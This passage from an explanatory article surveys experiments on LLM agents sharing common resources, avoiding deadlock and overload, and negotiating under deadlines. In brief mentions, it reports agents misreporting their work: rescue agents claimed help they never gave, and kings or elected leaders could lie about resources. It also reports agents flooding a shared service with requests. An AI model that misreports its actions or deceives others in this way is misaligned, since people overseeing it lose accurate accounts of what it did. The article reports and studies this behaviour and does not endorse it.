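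Besides prompting a moral question, the hint gave the agents the sustainable threshold, which the simulation had calculated, so they no longer had to work it out. They also all received the same number, which could serve as a common limit. This combination helped, but the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from thinking about everyone's behaviour.

### Lacking a limit, or ignoring one

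Even agents that understand regrowth have to divide the sustainable catch among themselves. They can do this in GovSim's monthly discussion, where about 54% of what agents said was negotiation and 45% was sharing information. Most conversations ended with a limit at or below the sustainable amount. Some groups were too cautious, and GPT-4-turbo often argued for a smaller catch than the lake could sustain. Piatti and colleagues also removed the discussion for the four models that had lasted the full twelve months in more than 10% of runs, and overuse rose by 22%.

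An agreed limit also has to change with the fish stock. Ten tons each is right when the lake is full, but too much when only 80 tons remain. If the agents remember the limit but not the reason for it, they can destroy the fishery even though they all obey it.

The remaining possibility is that members don't keep their word. GovSim allows this because agents choose their catches in private and nothing forces them to do what they said. Piatti and colleagues found that an agent that had caught more than the rest usually avoided the subject. Excuses and punishments together made up only 1% of what agents said. In Faulkner and colleagues' elections, GPT-4o agents with a competitive personality took about 11 units a cycle even after the group had chosen a policy, when the sustainable share of a full lake was about 6. But their prompts told them to put themselves first, so this is weak evidence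 of how often ordinary agents break an agreement.

### A small shortfall in an energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* removes discussion and tests how far demand must exceed supply before a group fails. Four copies of one model act as households that generate and use electricity. Each has its own battery and can draw on a shared reserve of up to 60 kWh. Each is instructed to keep its own power on, and can see how full the reserve is and how much energy will flow in, but not what the others have taken.

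The reserve regrows each round by

regrowth = r · S · (1 − S/K)

where S is the energy in the reserve, K is its capacity and r is the growth rate. Regrowth is zero when the reserve is empty or full, and peaks at rK/4 when it is half full. The four households together needed 11 kWh a round from the reserve, which started half full. The researchers kept this demand fixed and changed r, so that peak regrowth was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, with ten runs of 24 rounds for each model and setting.

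All three models preserved the reserve when peak regrowth at least matched demand. When demand was 10% higher than peak regrowth, the average reserve fell below half full between rounds 8 and 12. When demand was 20% higher, this happened between rounds 5 and 7, and 29 of the 30 runs ended with an effectively empty reserve. The harm was hard to see early in these runs because more than 93% of the electricity the households had to get from the utility grid came in the second half.

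Once the reserve falls below half full, it regrows more slowly as it shrinks, so the decline speeds up. If we ignore battery wear and any saving by the households, a steady draw of 11 kWh per round against a peak regrowth of 9.17 kWh shrinks the reserve by 1.8 kWh in the first round and 4.7 kWh in the eighth, and empties it in the tenth. The groups took about 14 to 20 rounds on average to empty it, so they must have used less or contributed something, but not enough to sustain the reserve.

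The depletion was avoidable. At the start, the gap of 1.83 kWh was about 0.46 kWh for each household, less than 5% of its night-time demand of 10 kWh. The researchers also calculated that a planner choosing one policy for all four households under the same rules could sustain the reserve in every setting.

A second calculation replaced the planner with four households that each cared only about their own electricity supply. If they valued each round at 95% of the one before it, so that electricity ten rounds ahead kept about 60% of its value, they also preserved the reserve. At 90%, which leaves about 35% after ten rounds, they drained it roughly as far as the language models had. Self-interest alone doesn't explain the depletion, because patient selfish agents would have avoided it.

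As the researchers acknowledge, limited planning, a poor understanding of regrowth and a failure to coordinate could each produce the same decline, so it doesn't show that the models actually discount the future at 10% a round. When the models were set to reason for longer, Gemini's average shortfall below the half-full level dropped from 46% to 10%, while GPT and Grok showed no significant change.

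### Choosing a leader

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that communities can sustain shared resources through monitoring, penalties that increase with repeated offences, and rules made at several levels. The households in the energy experiment had none of these. Several researchers have since added them to fisheries like GovSim's.

Faulkner and colleagues added elections. In the smaller version, four of eight agents stand for leader. Their personalities range from altruistic (giving most weight to the group's reward) through prosocial and individualistic to competitive. In each cycle, the candidates write policies for the fishery and the other four agents vote. The winner's policy guides everyone's next catch but isn't binding. For comparison, the researchers ran groups with one permanent leader and groups with none.

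Across all models and settings, groups with elected leaders survived 128.6% longer than groups with no leader and caught 55.4% more in total. They also survived 35.5% longer and caught 16.7% more than the average group with a permanent leader. The table shows results for eight GPT-4o agents whose prompts encouraged honesty.

| Leadership | Cycles survived, out of 6 | Runs reaching the end | Total catch |
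|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 0% | 118 |
| Elected | 4.5 | 63% | 179 |
| Permanent, prosocial | 5.8 | 90% | 221 |
| Permanent, altruistic | 5.2 | 80% | 182 |
| Permanent, individualistic | 3.2 | 40% | 165 |
| Permanent, competitive | 1.1 | 0% | 101 |

The permanent prosocial leader did better than elections here, and its success is the clearest support for the idea that groups fail because they lack a common limit. One agent's restraint can save only a few units of fish a cycle, far too little to turn certain collapse into 90% survival, so the other agents must have been following the leader's policy.

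Elections have a different advantage, since a group doesn't know in advance whether a permanent leader will be prosocial or competitive. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 voters generally favoured prosocial and altruistic candidates, and competitive ones often got no votes. But some of the benefit may have come from the candidates rather than the voting, because altruistic candidates in many groups took only about half of their sustainable share, which would have protected the lake whoever won. Their restraint also made the catch less even. On an index where 1 means equal shares, groups with elected leaders scored 0.79, and groups with a permanent prosocial leader 0.97.

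Faulkner and colleagues compare their design with Ostrom's eight principles for long-lasting commons. Leaders can propose rules, and the discussion lets all members take part in decisions and settle disputes. Monitoring is weaker because only the leader sees the true catches straight after the harvest, and it may misreport them. Rival candidates can expose a false report in later cycles, but they cannot punish it.

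### Penalties and self-written laws

Agents can protect a shared resource by punishing each other, as the trained agents in Perolat and colleagues' apple game did when they kept their stock going by temporarily knocking rivals out of play. Agents built on language models may be less willing to punish. Borah cites research in which models trained for extended reasoning tended to opt out of punishing others when doing so meant a loss for themselves, and more often took advantage of other members' contributions.

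Rehm let agents write penalties and other rules into the game by proposing laws, as short Python programs, after the harvest. A law can cap catches, fine agents for exceeding a cap, move savings between members or remove a member from the group. The software tests each proposal on a copy of the game and shows voters the results. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically in every later round. This follows Ostrom's principle that those bound by a rule should take part in changing it. It also stops agents from agreeing to a cap and then ignoring it.

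Rehm created three versions of the fishery. In each, the five agents together need 35 units a round. The ample version can supply 50. In the tight version, the lake's capacity declines until it can supply only 32.5, so the agents must save some of the early surplus. In the scarce version, capacity declines further, until the lake can supply only 28, exactly enough for four agents. One agent must then leave or starve unless the group has savings.

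The table gives results from 40 runs in each condition. An agent that its group removed by law doesn't count as starved.

| Fishery and rules | Full run, nobody starved | Full run, at least one agent left |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, no laws | 52.5% | 72.5% |
| Ample, laws | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Tight, no laws | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Tight, laws | 5.0% | 22.5% |
| Scarce, no laws | 0.0% | 20.0% |
| Scarce, laws | 2.5% | 25.0% |
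| Scarce, laws and extended reasoning | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Scarce, one agent can pass laws alone | 15.0% | 27.5% |
| Scarce, laws and a treasury of 100 units | 27.5% | 32.5% |

Laws seemed to help when fish were ample, but the improvement from 52.5% to 75% was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for six comparisons. Laws made almost no difference in the tight and scarce versions.

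Voting was part of the trouble in the scarce version. Across the three versions, agents proposed 2,171 laws under the standard rules and passed 531. They approved 35% of catch caps but only 1.6% of proposals whose preview listed a member for removal, which made up 17% of all proposals. Self-protection explains some of this, but in the scarce version even the agents that a proposal would spare voted for it only 18% of the time, compared with 6% for those it would remove.

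Many proposals were also too drastic. In the scarce version, 118 proposals named members for removal, and 91 of them tried to remove at least two at once, although a healthy lake could still have fed four. Only one of the 91 passed.

The way the software presented a proposal had a surprisingly large effect on approval. Rehm put one removal law to repeated votes, changing when the removal would happen. Approval was 8.3% when the agent would leave immediately and the preview named it, and 54.7% when the removal would come later and the preview showed no effects. Voters generally understood what the delayed law would do, since two-thirds mentioned the removal in their explanations. When the removal was immediate and the preview gave the number of agents removed but no name, approval was 15%, so the delay mattered more than anonymity.

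Instructions also changed votes. In a severe shortage, agents accepted their own removal in 34% of votes without added instructions. This rose to 91% after one sentence about duty to the community and dropped to 2.5% after one about self-interest. Support for removing another agent fell by 10 percentage points when voters read that the agent would not survive, and by 28 points when they read that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning. Agents were evidently more willing to ignore harm to a peer than a breach of procedure, at least with Rehm's wording.

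When one agent could pass laws without a vote, every removal law took effect, but only 15% of groups finished without starvation. That agent passed slightly fewer laws than groups that voted, so concentrated power may not have been the only difference. Groups may also have starved because they acted too late. In all seven runs where the first removal came in the first three rounds, the group finished without starvation. Where it came in round 6 or later, one group in six did. But the groups that acted early may have been healthier to begin with.

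Extended reasoning and a treasury were equally successful in the scarce version, but they worked differently. With extended reasoning, agents proposed more removals and approved a higher share of them, and all 11 successful groups had reduced their membership. With the treasury, 10 of the 11 successful groups kept all five members by sharing out the reserve. A treasury of 100 units could cover the final shortfall of 7 units a round for 14 rounds, longer than the whole run. Yet 29 of the 40 groups with a treasury failed, which suggests that many were still overfishing or never shared out the money, and that choosing whom to remove was not their main obstacle.

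### When one member has more power

Most of these games give all agents the same rights over the harvest. Borah's simulation, SOVSIM, gives them different rights. It is modelled on a laboratory experiment that Ostrom ran with James Cox and James Walker, in which people played bosses and kings. Four agents share a pool that starts at $120. After each round, the money left in the pool doubles, up to the starting amount. An ordinary agent can take up to $30. A boss has the same cap but acts last, after seeing what the others took. A king also acts last and can take everything that remains. In another version, the king announces the size of the pool beforehand and may lie about it.

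Averaged over eleven models, the share of runs that lasted twelve rounds was 34.5% lower with a boss than with four equal agents, 72.7% lower with a king, and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie. The table shows that survival rates varied widely among the six models in the main results. Each rate is based on five runs.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
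| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Emptying the pool was usually a mistake even for the king. If the other three each take $15, $75 is left. A king that takes all of it earns 25 and nothing afterwards. A king that also takes $15 earns 5 from that and 15 from its quarter of the remaining $60, or 20 in total, and the pool grows back to $120 for the next round. Taking everything therefore makes sense only in the last round. In Borah's examples of successful runs, GPT-4o and o3 kings took little at first and a large share at the end.

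Better reasoning by the other agents did not save the pool. In a separate test, o4-mini identified every false announcement by a king, but all its groups with a king who made false announcements collapsed, after 1.2 rounds on average. Knowing the limit also helps little when the most powerful member doesn't apply it. GPT-4o-mini always chose a sustainable amount in a test with a single decision, but as king it took about 96% of what the others had left.

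### Telling agents how to regard one another

In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) kept GovSim's rules but changed the relationships between its agents. Each prompt described whether pairs of agents liked each other, trusted each other's statements or were open to each other's proposals. They varied the share of positive and negative relationships and tested four models in groups of three and five.

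Groups with only positive relationships generally managed the fishery better than those with only negative ones. For groups of three, the difference was clear in 10 of 12 combinations of model and type of relationship. Both exceptions involved Qwen-3-32B.

That result is weaker than it may seem, because a designer would normally compare friendly instructions with no instructions about relationships. Compared with no such instructions, the benefit of friendly ones in groups of five depended on the model. GPT-4.1 did about as well either way. Llama-3.3-70B improved substantially in several arrangements, while GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-3-32B did better in some and worse in others. Even telling agents that their relationships were neutral changed the results compared with saying nothing.

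Shen and colleagues think that positive relationships make agents converge faster, whether or not the result is sensible. That helps in a fishery, where a group needs to settle on a common limit. In debates over questions with a correct answer, groups with fully positive relationships usually gave less accurate final answers than groups with no stated relationships. Some groups agreed more often but were right less often.

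## Why do agents block one another when they need the same thing at once?

Agents often block one another because they think alike. If they share a model, instructions and a view of the situation, they tend to try to use the same thing at the same moment, even if taking turns would be better for all of them.

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), thirty agents built on one model started work at the same time on a computer game in a shared code repository. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". There was no shortage of names, so similarity alone caused the clash. In another experiment, each agent had to create something impressive, and over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself, although they could have discussed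 their plans. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models.

Similar choices do little harm when they only produce a duplicate name, but they can stop work altogether when agents compete for a few access slots. This happens either because every agent is waiting for another or because too many request access at once.

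### Deadlock

In a deadlock, each agent in a group waits for something that another one holds, so none can continue. Operating systems textbooks give four conditions that must all be present for a deadlock to occur, so removing any one of them prevents it. The conditions are that only one agent can use a resource at a time (mutual exclusion), agents keep what they have while they wait for more (hold and wait), nobody can take a resource from its holder (no preemption), and the agents form a ring in which each waits for the next (circular wait).

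The rules of the dining philosophers puzzle include most of this. In LMU's *Dining Philosophers*, a university teaching page, two philosophers can't use the same chopstick at the same time, and neither may take one from a neighbour who is eating. The philosophers can still avoid getting stuck by putting down what they hold or by not forming a ring.

When five identical agents all take the left fork, as in the earlier example, each waits for the next in a ring, and this happens every time. Putting the forks down doesn't help if all five do it together and then start again. They would keep moving without ever eating, which programmers call livelock.

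If each agent instead tosses a coin to choose a side, a ring forms immediately only if all five choose the same side, which happens with probability 2 · (1/2)^5 = 1/16. Otherwise, two neighbours reach for the same fork and one of them goes without, which leaves a gap in the ring.

DPBench, a test that Hasan and BusiReddyGari published in February 2026 and later revised, measures where LLM agents fall between these extremes. At each step an agent can take the left fork, take the right fork, release what it holds or wait. The agents choose simultaneously in one version and one at a time in the other, where each sees the result of the moves before its own. The table shows how often games with five philosophers and no messages ended in deadlock. The brackets give 95% intervals, since each rate comes from only 20 or 30 games.

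| Agents | Simultaneous choices | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% (11–47) | 0% (0–16) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (34–74) | 60% (39–78) |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% (48–86) | 25% (11–47) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% (74–97) | 0% (0–11) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% (59–88) | 0% (0–11) |
| Random moves | 13% (5–30) | 0% (0–11) |

When agents chose at the same time, every model deadlocked more often than agents that moved at random, though for GPT-5.2 the difference could be due to chance. Three of the models never deadlocked when agents took turns.

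Claude Opus 4.5 did no better with turns, but for a different reason. Its agents spent about 36% of their moves waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini's, and many of their games stalled. Hasan and BusiReddyGari also count a game as deadlocked if it makes no progress for a set number of steps, so the rates in the table include both games blocked by a ring of held forks and games in which agents just kept waiting.

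In one recorded game, sensible but incomplete reasoning led three GPT-5.2 agents into a ring. Each decided to take the right fork first, because a consistent order helps to avoid deadlock. But when all of them take the right fork at once, each holds the fork that a neighbor needs. The classic solution numbers the forks around the table and has every diner take the lower-numbered of its two forks first. The diner between the last fork and the first then reaches to the opposite side from everyone else, so no ring can form.

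Larger groups deadlocked less. With ten philosophers choosing simultaneously, Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90% to 10% (interval 3–26) and Llama's from 77% to 17% (7–34). Perfect copies would deadlock at any size, so these agents must have varied somewhat, and a deadlock among ten requires more of them to make the same choice. But each extra philosopher also adds a fork, and the share who can eat at once rises from 0.4 to 0.5, so the result doesn't suggest that adding agents to a fixed resource makes sharing easier.

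### Overload

Agents can also block a service without holding anything, by requesting it too often. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote background programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. This is partly a social dilemma, because an agent that asks more often than the others is more likely to get the next free place. Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs the system could have handled, so the run shows wasted effort more clearly than lost work.

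How often agents overload a service and how badly they do so are separate questions. Suppose seven agents share two slots, a capacity ratio of 2/7 or about 0.29, and each asks in a given round with probability 2/7. If they choose independently, the chance that at most two of them ask is

(5/7)^7 + 7 · (2/7) · (5/7)^6 + 21 · (2/7)^2 · (5/7)^5 ≈ 0.09 + 0.27 + 0.32 = 0.68

so requests exceed the slots in about 32% of rounds. If the seven always make the same choice, this happens in only 29% of rounds, which seems slightly better. But all seven then ask every time, and in the other 71% of rounds both slots stay empty. On average, the independent agents make 0.46 requests too many per round, and the identical ones 1.43.

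In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) tested this game with seven agents and one to six slots. The agents ran on six language models with 124 to 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Johnson chose them to represent software that runs on a car or a medical device without an internet connection.

In each round, the model receives the numbers of requests in recent rounds and predicts the next number. Ordinary code, which knows the capacity, adds up the probabilities of all the numbers that would fit. Call this total f. The agent then asks for a slot with probability

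d · f + (1 − d) · (1 − f)

where d is its disposition, between 0 and 1. If f is 0.3, an agent with d = 1 follows the forecast and asks 30% of the time, while one with d = 0 does the opposite and asks 70% of the time. When the requests fit, the agents that asked gain a point and the rest lose one. When they don't fit, the agents that held back gain the point.

Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

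| Level | How the agents choose |
|---|---|
| 1 | Independent coin tosses, weighted by the capacity ratio |
| 2 | Identical models, with dispositions that adapt to reward |
| 3 | Different models, each following its own forecast |
| 4 | Different models, with dispositions that adapt to reward |
| 5 | As level 4, plus code that sorts agents into groups with similar dispositions |

Johnson calculated the results for levels 1 and 2, and simulated the others for 500 rounds from each of 20 random starts. When slots were scarce, level 1 overloaded the system least and level 2 most. With four or more slots, levels 4 and 5 did best, and their overloads became rare. The curves crossed near a capacity ratio of 0.5, as they also did with 11 and 15 agents. He concludes that sophistication harms a group when resources are scarce and helps it when they are plentiful.

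Johnson attributes this to the size of the groups. At level 5, the agents usually split into two opposing blocs of three and one agent on its own. Three agents moving together cause smaller swings in demand than seven do, and with two slots the grouping reduced overload by about 12 percentage points compared with level 4. When there are enough slots, a whole bloc fits within the capacity. However, Johnson added code that forms the blocs, and he leaves open whether such agents would form them without it.

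Level 1 also has an advantage in this comparison that is unrelated to its simplicity, because its coins are weighted by the exact capacity ratio. At levels 3 to 5, the code uses the capacity to interpret each forecast, but no agent knows how many slots or rivals there are, and nothing adjusts how often it asks to fit those numbers. The table below shows how much this information helps by giving the calculated chance of overload for seven agents that toss either coins weighted by the capacity ratio or fair coins.

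| Slots | Coin weighted by the capacity ratio | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The fair coin involves no language model, learning or groups, yet it also goes from worse to better between three and four slots, close to a ratio of 0.5. Any agents that ask about half the time regardless of capacity would produce a similar crossover. Johnson's level 5 agents seem to have behaved roughly this way. With one slot they overloaded the system in 91.5% of rounds, and with more than four slots the average number asking stayed around three or four. They therefore rarely overloaded the system when slots were plentiful partly because they left some unused.

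This weakens Johnson's advice that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give the cars identical cheap software. The experiment supports telling each car the capacity ratio, which might help sophisticated agents just as much. Among agents that adapted to reward, the identical ones did worst, so the experiment doesn't show that different models are worse than identical ones under scarcity.

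Johnson also reports that some agents do very well while the system fails. With one slot, the level 5 agents that followed their forecasts won 84% of the time. But in an overloaded round, the winners are the agents that didn't request the resource, so most of those wins must have come from scoring points without using it.

More capable models may not avoid the problem. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) found that LLM agents in a similar game often did worse than coin tosses, and that the more capable agents failed more often.

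### Giving each agent a different part

A fixed rule can break the similarity between agents by assigning them different actions. Hasan and BusiReddyGari numbered the philosophers and added a paragraph to the prompt with instructions for even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had deadlocked most, then had no deadlocks in 20 games (interval 0–16%). Its agents together ate 0.73 meals per step, up from 0.15.

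The rule divided meals unequally. On a scale where 1 means equal meals, the group scored 0.41, the lowest of the three prompts that prevented most deadlocks. The simulation's rules suggest that two of the five philosophers never ate, because when two agents reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered one gets it and can claim it again as soon as it has finished eating. A rule that prevents deadlock can still starve an agent, so a fixed order usually needs to rotate.

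Messages helped only when agents could finish discussing their plans before moving. When they could send one message with each move, it arrived after the sender had acted. Four of the five models showed no clear change, while GPT-5.2 went from 5 deadlocks in 20 games to 13. In the first version of the study, agents did what they had announced only 29–44% of the time. Gemini's agents did much better with three rounds of discussion before each move. They had no deadlocks in 20 games, but the discussion required four to five times as many calls to the model. With five rounds, they had one deadlock in 20 games. Letting agents remember the last three or five steps made no detectable difference.

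Hasan and BusiReddyGari read these results as evidence that the protocol matters more than the model. That seems right for Gemini, but they didn't try the extra prompts and longer discussions on any other model.

Rules about forks work because the designer knows in advance that the agents must separate. Some tasks require them to meet instead, and many require both. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DivvyBench, a test that covers all these cases. Two agents that cannot communicate have ten steps to clear eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table. Some targets count only if exactly one agent selects them, others only if both select them in the same step. Yuan and colleagues call the difficulty the symmetry trap, in which similar agents collide when they should split up, and whatever drives them apart also keeps them from meeting when they should.

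They compared several ways of prompting Qwen3.5-35B, a mid-sized open model. One prompt asked for ordinary reasoning about the situation. Another used theory of mind, in which each agent predicts its partner's move and responds accordingly. In their own method, each agent works out whether its role already assigns it a part, and whether the targets have to be shared, divided or taken in sequence. Each agent then derives a plan for the whole team and carries out its own part. For example, both agents might sort the targets by name, with the leader starting at the top and the follower at the bottom. The table shows the share of runs in which the pair cleared every target, first when both saw the targets in the same order and then when one saw the list reversed.

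| Prompt | Must split, same list | Must split, one reversed | Must meet, same list | Must meet, one reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 41% | 95% | 97% | 0% |
| Theory of mind | 73% | 85% | 87% | 1% |
| Theory of scene | 99% | 99% | 100% | 93% |

Using ordinary reasoning, both agents chose whichever target stood out on their list. This was ideal when they had to meet but poor when they had to split up. Reversing one agent's list swapped the two results, even though the agents' model and reasoning stayed the same.

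Agents using theory of mind predicted their partners correctly about 92% of the time when they had to meet, but only about 30% of the time when they had to split up, which is when prediction mattered most. When an agent tries to predict a copy of itself, it arrives at its own first choice. If each expects the other to take the red ball, both take the blue one. In DPBench, a theory-of-mind prompt did cut Gemini's deadlocks to 5%, but it also advised agents to consider waiting if everyone was likely to grab at once, and that advice may explain most of the drop.

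Even a good plan needs a way to tell the agents apart. When Yuan and colleagues used their own prompt with identical descriptions of the two agents and turned off random variation in the model's output, the pair succeeded in only 0.7% of runs where they had to split. Calling them A0 and A1 raised this to 92.7%, and calling them leader and follower raised it to 100%. Both pairs of labels carry the same information, so the gain from 92.7% to 100% came from wording. But labels aren't enough by themselves, because the agents also had them in the ordinary reasoning runs and still collided.

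The theory-of-scene prompt also names the three kinds of task in the tests, which gives it an advantage over more general prompts. Adding the same guidance to the theory-of-mind prompt raised its success at splitting to 89% but lowered its success at meeting to 69%, so the guidance doesn't fully explain the theory-of-scene results. The theory-of-scene prompt also helped in the fishery and the other GovSim scenarios that Piatti and colleagues designed, where five agents sustained the resource for an average of 85% of the twelve months, compared with 32% under theory of mind.

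### Randomness and mixed models

Randomness separates agents that have no labels at all, but it can't do so reliably in a single step. Yuan and colleagues prove that if two agents draw independently from the same set of probabilities over eight targets, they pick different ones at most 7/8 of the time. The chance that they clear all eight in the minimum of four steps is at most

7/8 · 5/6 · 3/4 · 1/2 ≈ 0.27

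because each successful step removes two targets and makes the next collision more likely.

Ten steps leave room for six collisions, so two agents that were equally likely to choose any remaining target would clear them all about 98% of the time. The language models, given identical descriptions, succeeded in only 11% of runs, even at the most random output setting tested. More randomness makes a model pick its second and third choices more often, but it doesn't make all choices equally likely. A designer who wants a random choice should probably use ordinary code to draw the number.

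Random choices also take time. Hasan and BusiReddyGari prompted agents to occasionally wait a turn or two instead of always grabbing a fork. This removed deadlock in 20 games with Gemini, but the group ate 0.28 meals per step, well under half as many as with the numbered rule. Network engineers have long used a similar method for flooded queues like Anthropic's. A program that fails to get through waits for a random time, and waits longer after each further failure. This slows everyone down a little, and it works only if nobody gains by ignoring it. Random choices do harm when agents have to meet, because two agents choosing evenly among eight targets will pick the same one only an eighth of the time.

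Using different models in one team helps, but sometimes only modestly. When Yuan and colleagues paired Qwen3.5-35B with Gemma-4-26B, a model from another developer, success at splitting under ordinary reasoning rose only from 41% to 53%, and the two models still often chose the same targets. The gain was larger, from 57% to 87%, with a prompt that had made identical agents reject every arbitrary convention. Two copies of GPT-OSS-20B, however, succeeded in 93% of runs with ordinary reasoning, far more than the mixed pair. Developers therefore have to test each combination, and the result may change when one of the models is replaced, whereas a numbered rule works with any agents that can follow it.

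## What does time pressure do to a team?

Most methods of preventing agents from interfering with each other take time, and many tasks leave little to spare. A team can also fail because its members ignore an approaching deadline, the situation changes while they are deciding, or they respond to one another too late.

### Letting the time run out

A language model has no built-in clock, so an agent knows how much time is left only if it is told or works it out. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, tested whether agents work it out for themselves.

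Two agents, a hiring manager and a job candidate, negotiate a job package, including salary, vacation days and the start date. Each has a private table showing what every option is worth to it. The agents want the same outcome on some items and different outcomes on others. They can also trade across some items, each giving up something it values little for something it values more. They take turns sending messages, each with a full proposal. The other agent can accept, make a counter-offer, or leave and take a fixed outside option.

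The negotiations lasted up to 240, 300 or 360 seconds. To imitate speech, the program deducted time for each message at 150 words a minute, and the agents knew this. They learned the time limit at the start, and in one of the two versions they also saw the seconds left at every turn. With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a model that powered ChatGPT at the time, agents closed 12 of 300 deals (4%) without the countdown and 97 of 300 (32%) with it.

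The agents accepted offers more often with the countdown. For an offer of a given value under a given deadline, the odds of acceptance were 6.4 times higher. First and final proposals were worth almost the same with and without the countdown, and the negotiations contained about the same number of words.

The agents also had enough skill and enough chances to agree. When the limit was five messages instead of a number of seconds, 99% of pairs reached a deal, and at least 98% did with limits of six to nine. With a time limit, pairs without a countdown exchanged 6.7 messages on average, so most had time for five. An average message took about 37 seconds to "speak", so a pair with 240 seconds needed to realise that the sixth message was probably the last. Sehgal and colleagues note that a turn limit also makes the task easier in other ways, because agents don't have to estimate how long a message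 takes, and a long message uses no more of the limit than a short one.

In May 2026 the researchers tested two simpler substitutes for the countdown. One repeated the original time limit at every turn, and the other told agents to estimate the elapsed and remaining time before acting. The researchers ran each substitute alongside new runs of the two original versions. The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, with each figure based on 300 negotiations.

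| Model and substitute | Limit stated once | With the substitute | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, limit repeated | 40.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest, limit repeated | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, limit repeated | 19.0% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4.1, told to estimate | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest, told to estimate | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to estimate | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

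GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed more deals with its own estimates than with an exact countdown. It could evidently use time to guide its decisions, but didn't do so until the prompt told it to. The same instruction made no difference to GPT-5-mini until the researchers removed the simulated speaking time. The instruction then cut the share of deals GPT-5-mini closed at the three deadlines from 98%, 98% and 95% to 21%, 52% and 60%. The cause is uncertain, but the extra reasoning may have used up real seconds, which would fit the improvement at longer deadlines.

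An earlier variant replaced the countdown in seconds with a note at every turn saying that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency. GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed more deals with this note than with the countdown, although the note didn't say how much time was left. This model seems to have had more trouble turning time pressure into a decision to accept than knowing how much time remained. A permanent note of urgency could backfire where patience helps, since it would also push agents to settle when they had plenty of time.

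In a rescue game, agents also responded to urgency stated in words. Silva and Macharet (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Solve Collaborative Tasks?*, had agents carry water, food and medicine through a set of rooms to victims, some of them labelled urgent. All eight models, which had 14 to 32 billion parameters, needed fewer steps to help urgent victims than a fixed rule did. The rule was easy to beat on this measure because it used urgency only to break ties. It still rescued more people, 34 compared with 28.5 for the best model and 20 for the worst. Agents ended missions early, went to the wrong rooms or reported help they had never given. The game had a 60-step limit and no clock, so the results show that models understand an urgent label but reveal little about how they handle a deadline.

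Sehgal and colleagues tested countdowns on ten model configurations and found a statistically significant benefit in only five. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost no deals under any condition, so we can't tell whether the cause was poor timekeeping or poor bargaining. Other agents were too slow. Qwen3-8B closed about 31% of deals with its reasoning mode off, with or without a countdown. With the mode on, it generated about 2,500 tokens of reasoning before each message and closed 3% of deals with a countdown and none without one. GPT-5 was also slow, averaging about 2.5 messages per negotiation.

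A countdown seems to help most when there is just enough time to close a deal. Without simulated speaking time, it raised the share of GPT-5.1-chat-latest pairs that closed a deal from 1% to 84% at 30 seconds, but only from 0% to 3% at 15 seconds. With 120 seconds or more, every pair closed a deal with or without the countdown.

These results come from a negotiation between two parties, which limits what they show about teamwork. Each agent earned points for its own side, so some refusals may have been hard bargaining, although the same incentives led to agreement under turn limits. The experiment does show that agents can know the deadline, have an acceptable option in front of them and still let the time run out. A team member faces much the same choice when it must decide whether to keep improving its part or hand it over. But two agents taking turns over one decision can't show how a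 team divides its time among subtasks, or what happens when only some members can see the clock. The experiment also didn't compare the agents with people, who might do just as badly after hearing the limit once.

### A world that doesn't wait

In the hiring game, the package on offer stays the same while an agent thinks. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a shooting game in which the surroundings can change during that time. In the game's cooperative level, four agents have five minutes to collect coins while turrets fire at them. Each agent sees only its own view, and they can't communicate. The game runs either in a paused mode, which waits until all agents have decided, or in a continuous mode, which advances every 250 or 40 milliseconds whether or not they have. A similar level has only one agent. Scores range from 0 to 1.

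| Player | Median decision time | Team, paused | Team, 250 ms | Team, 40 ms | Alone, paused | Alone, 250 ms | Alone, 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
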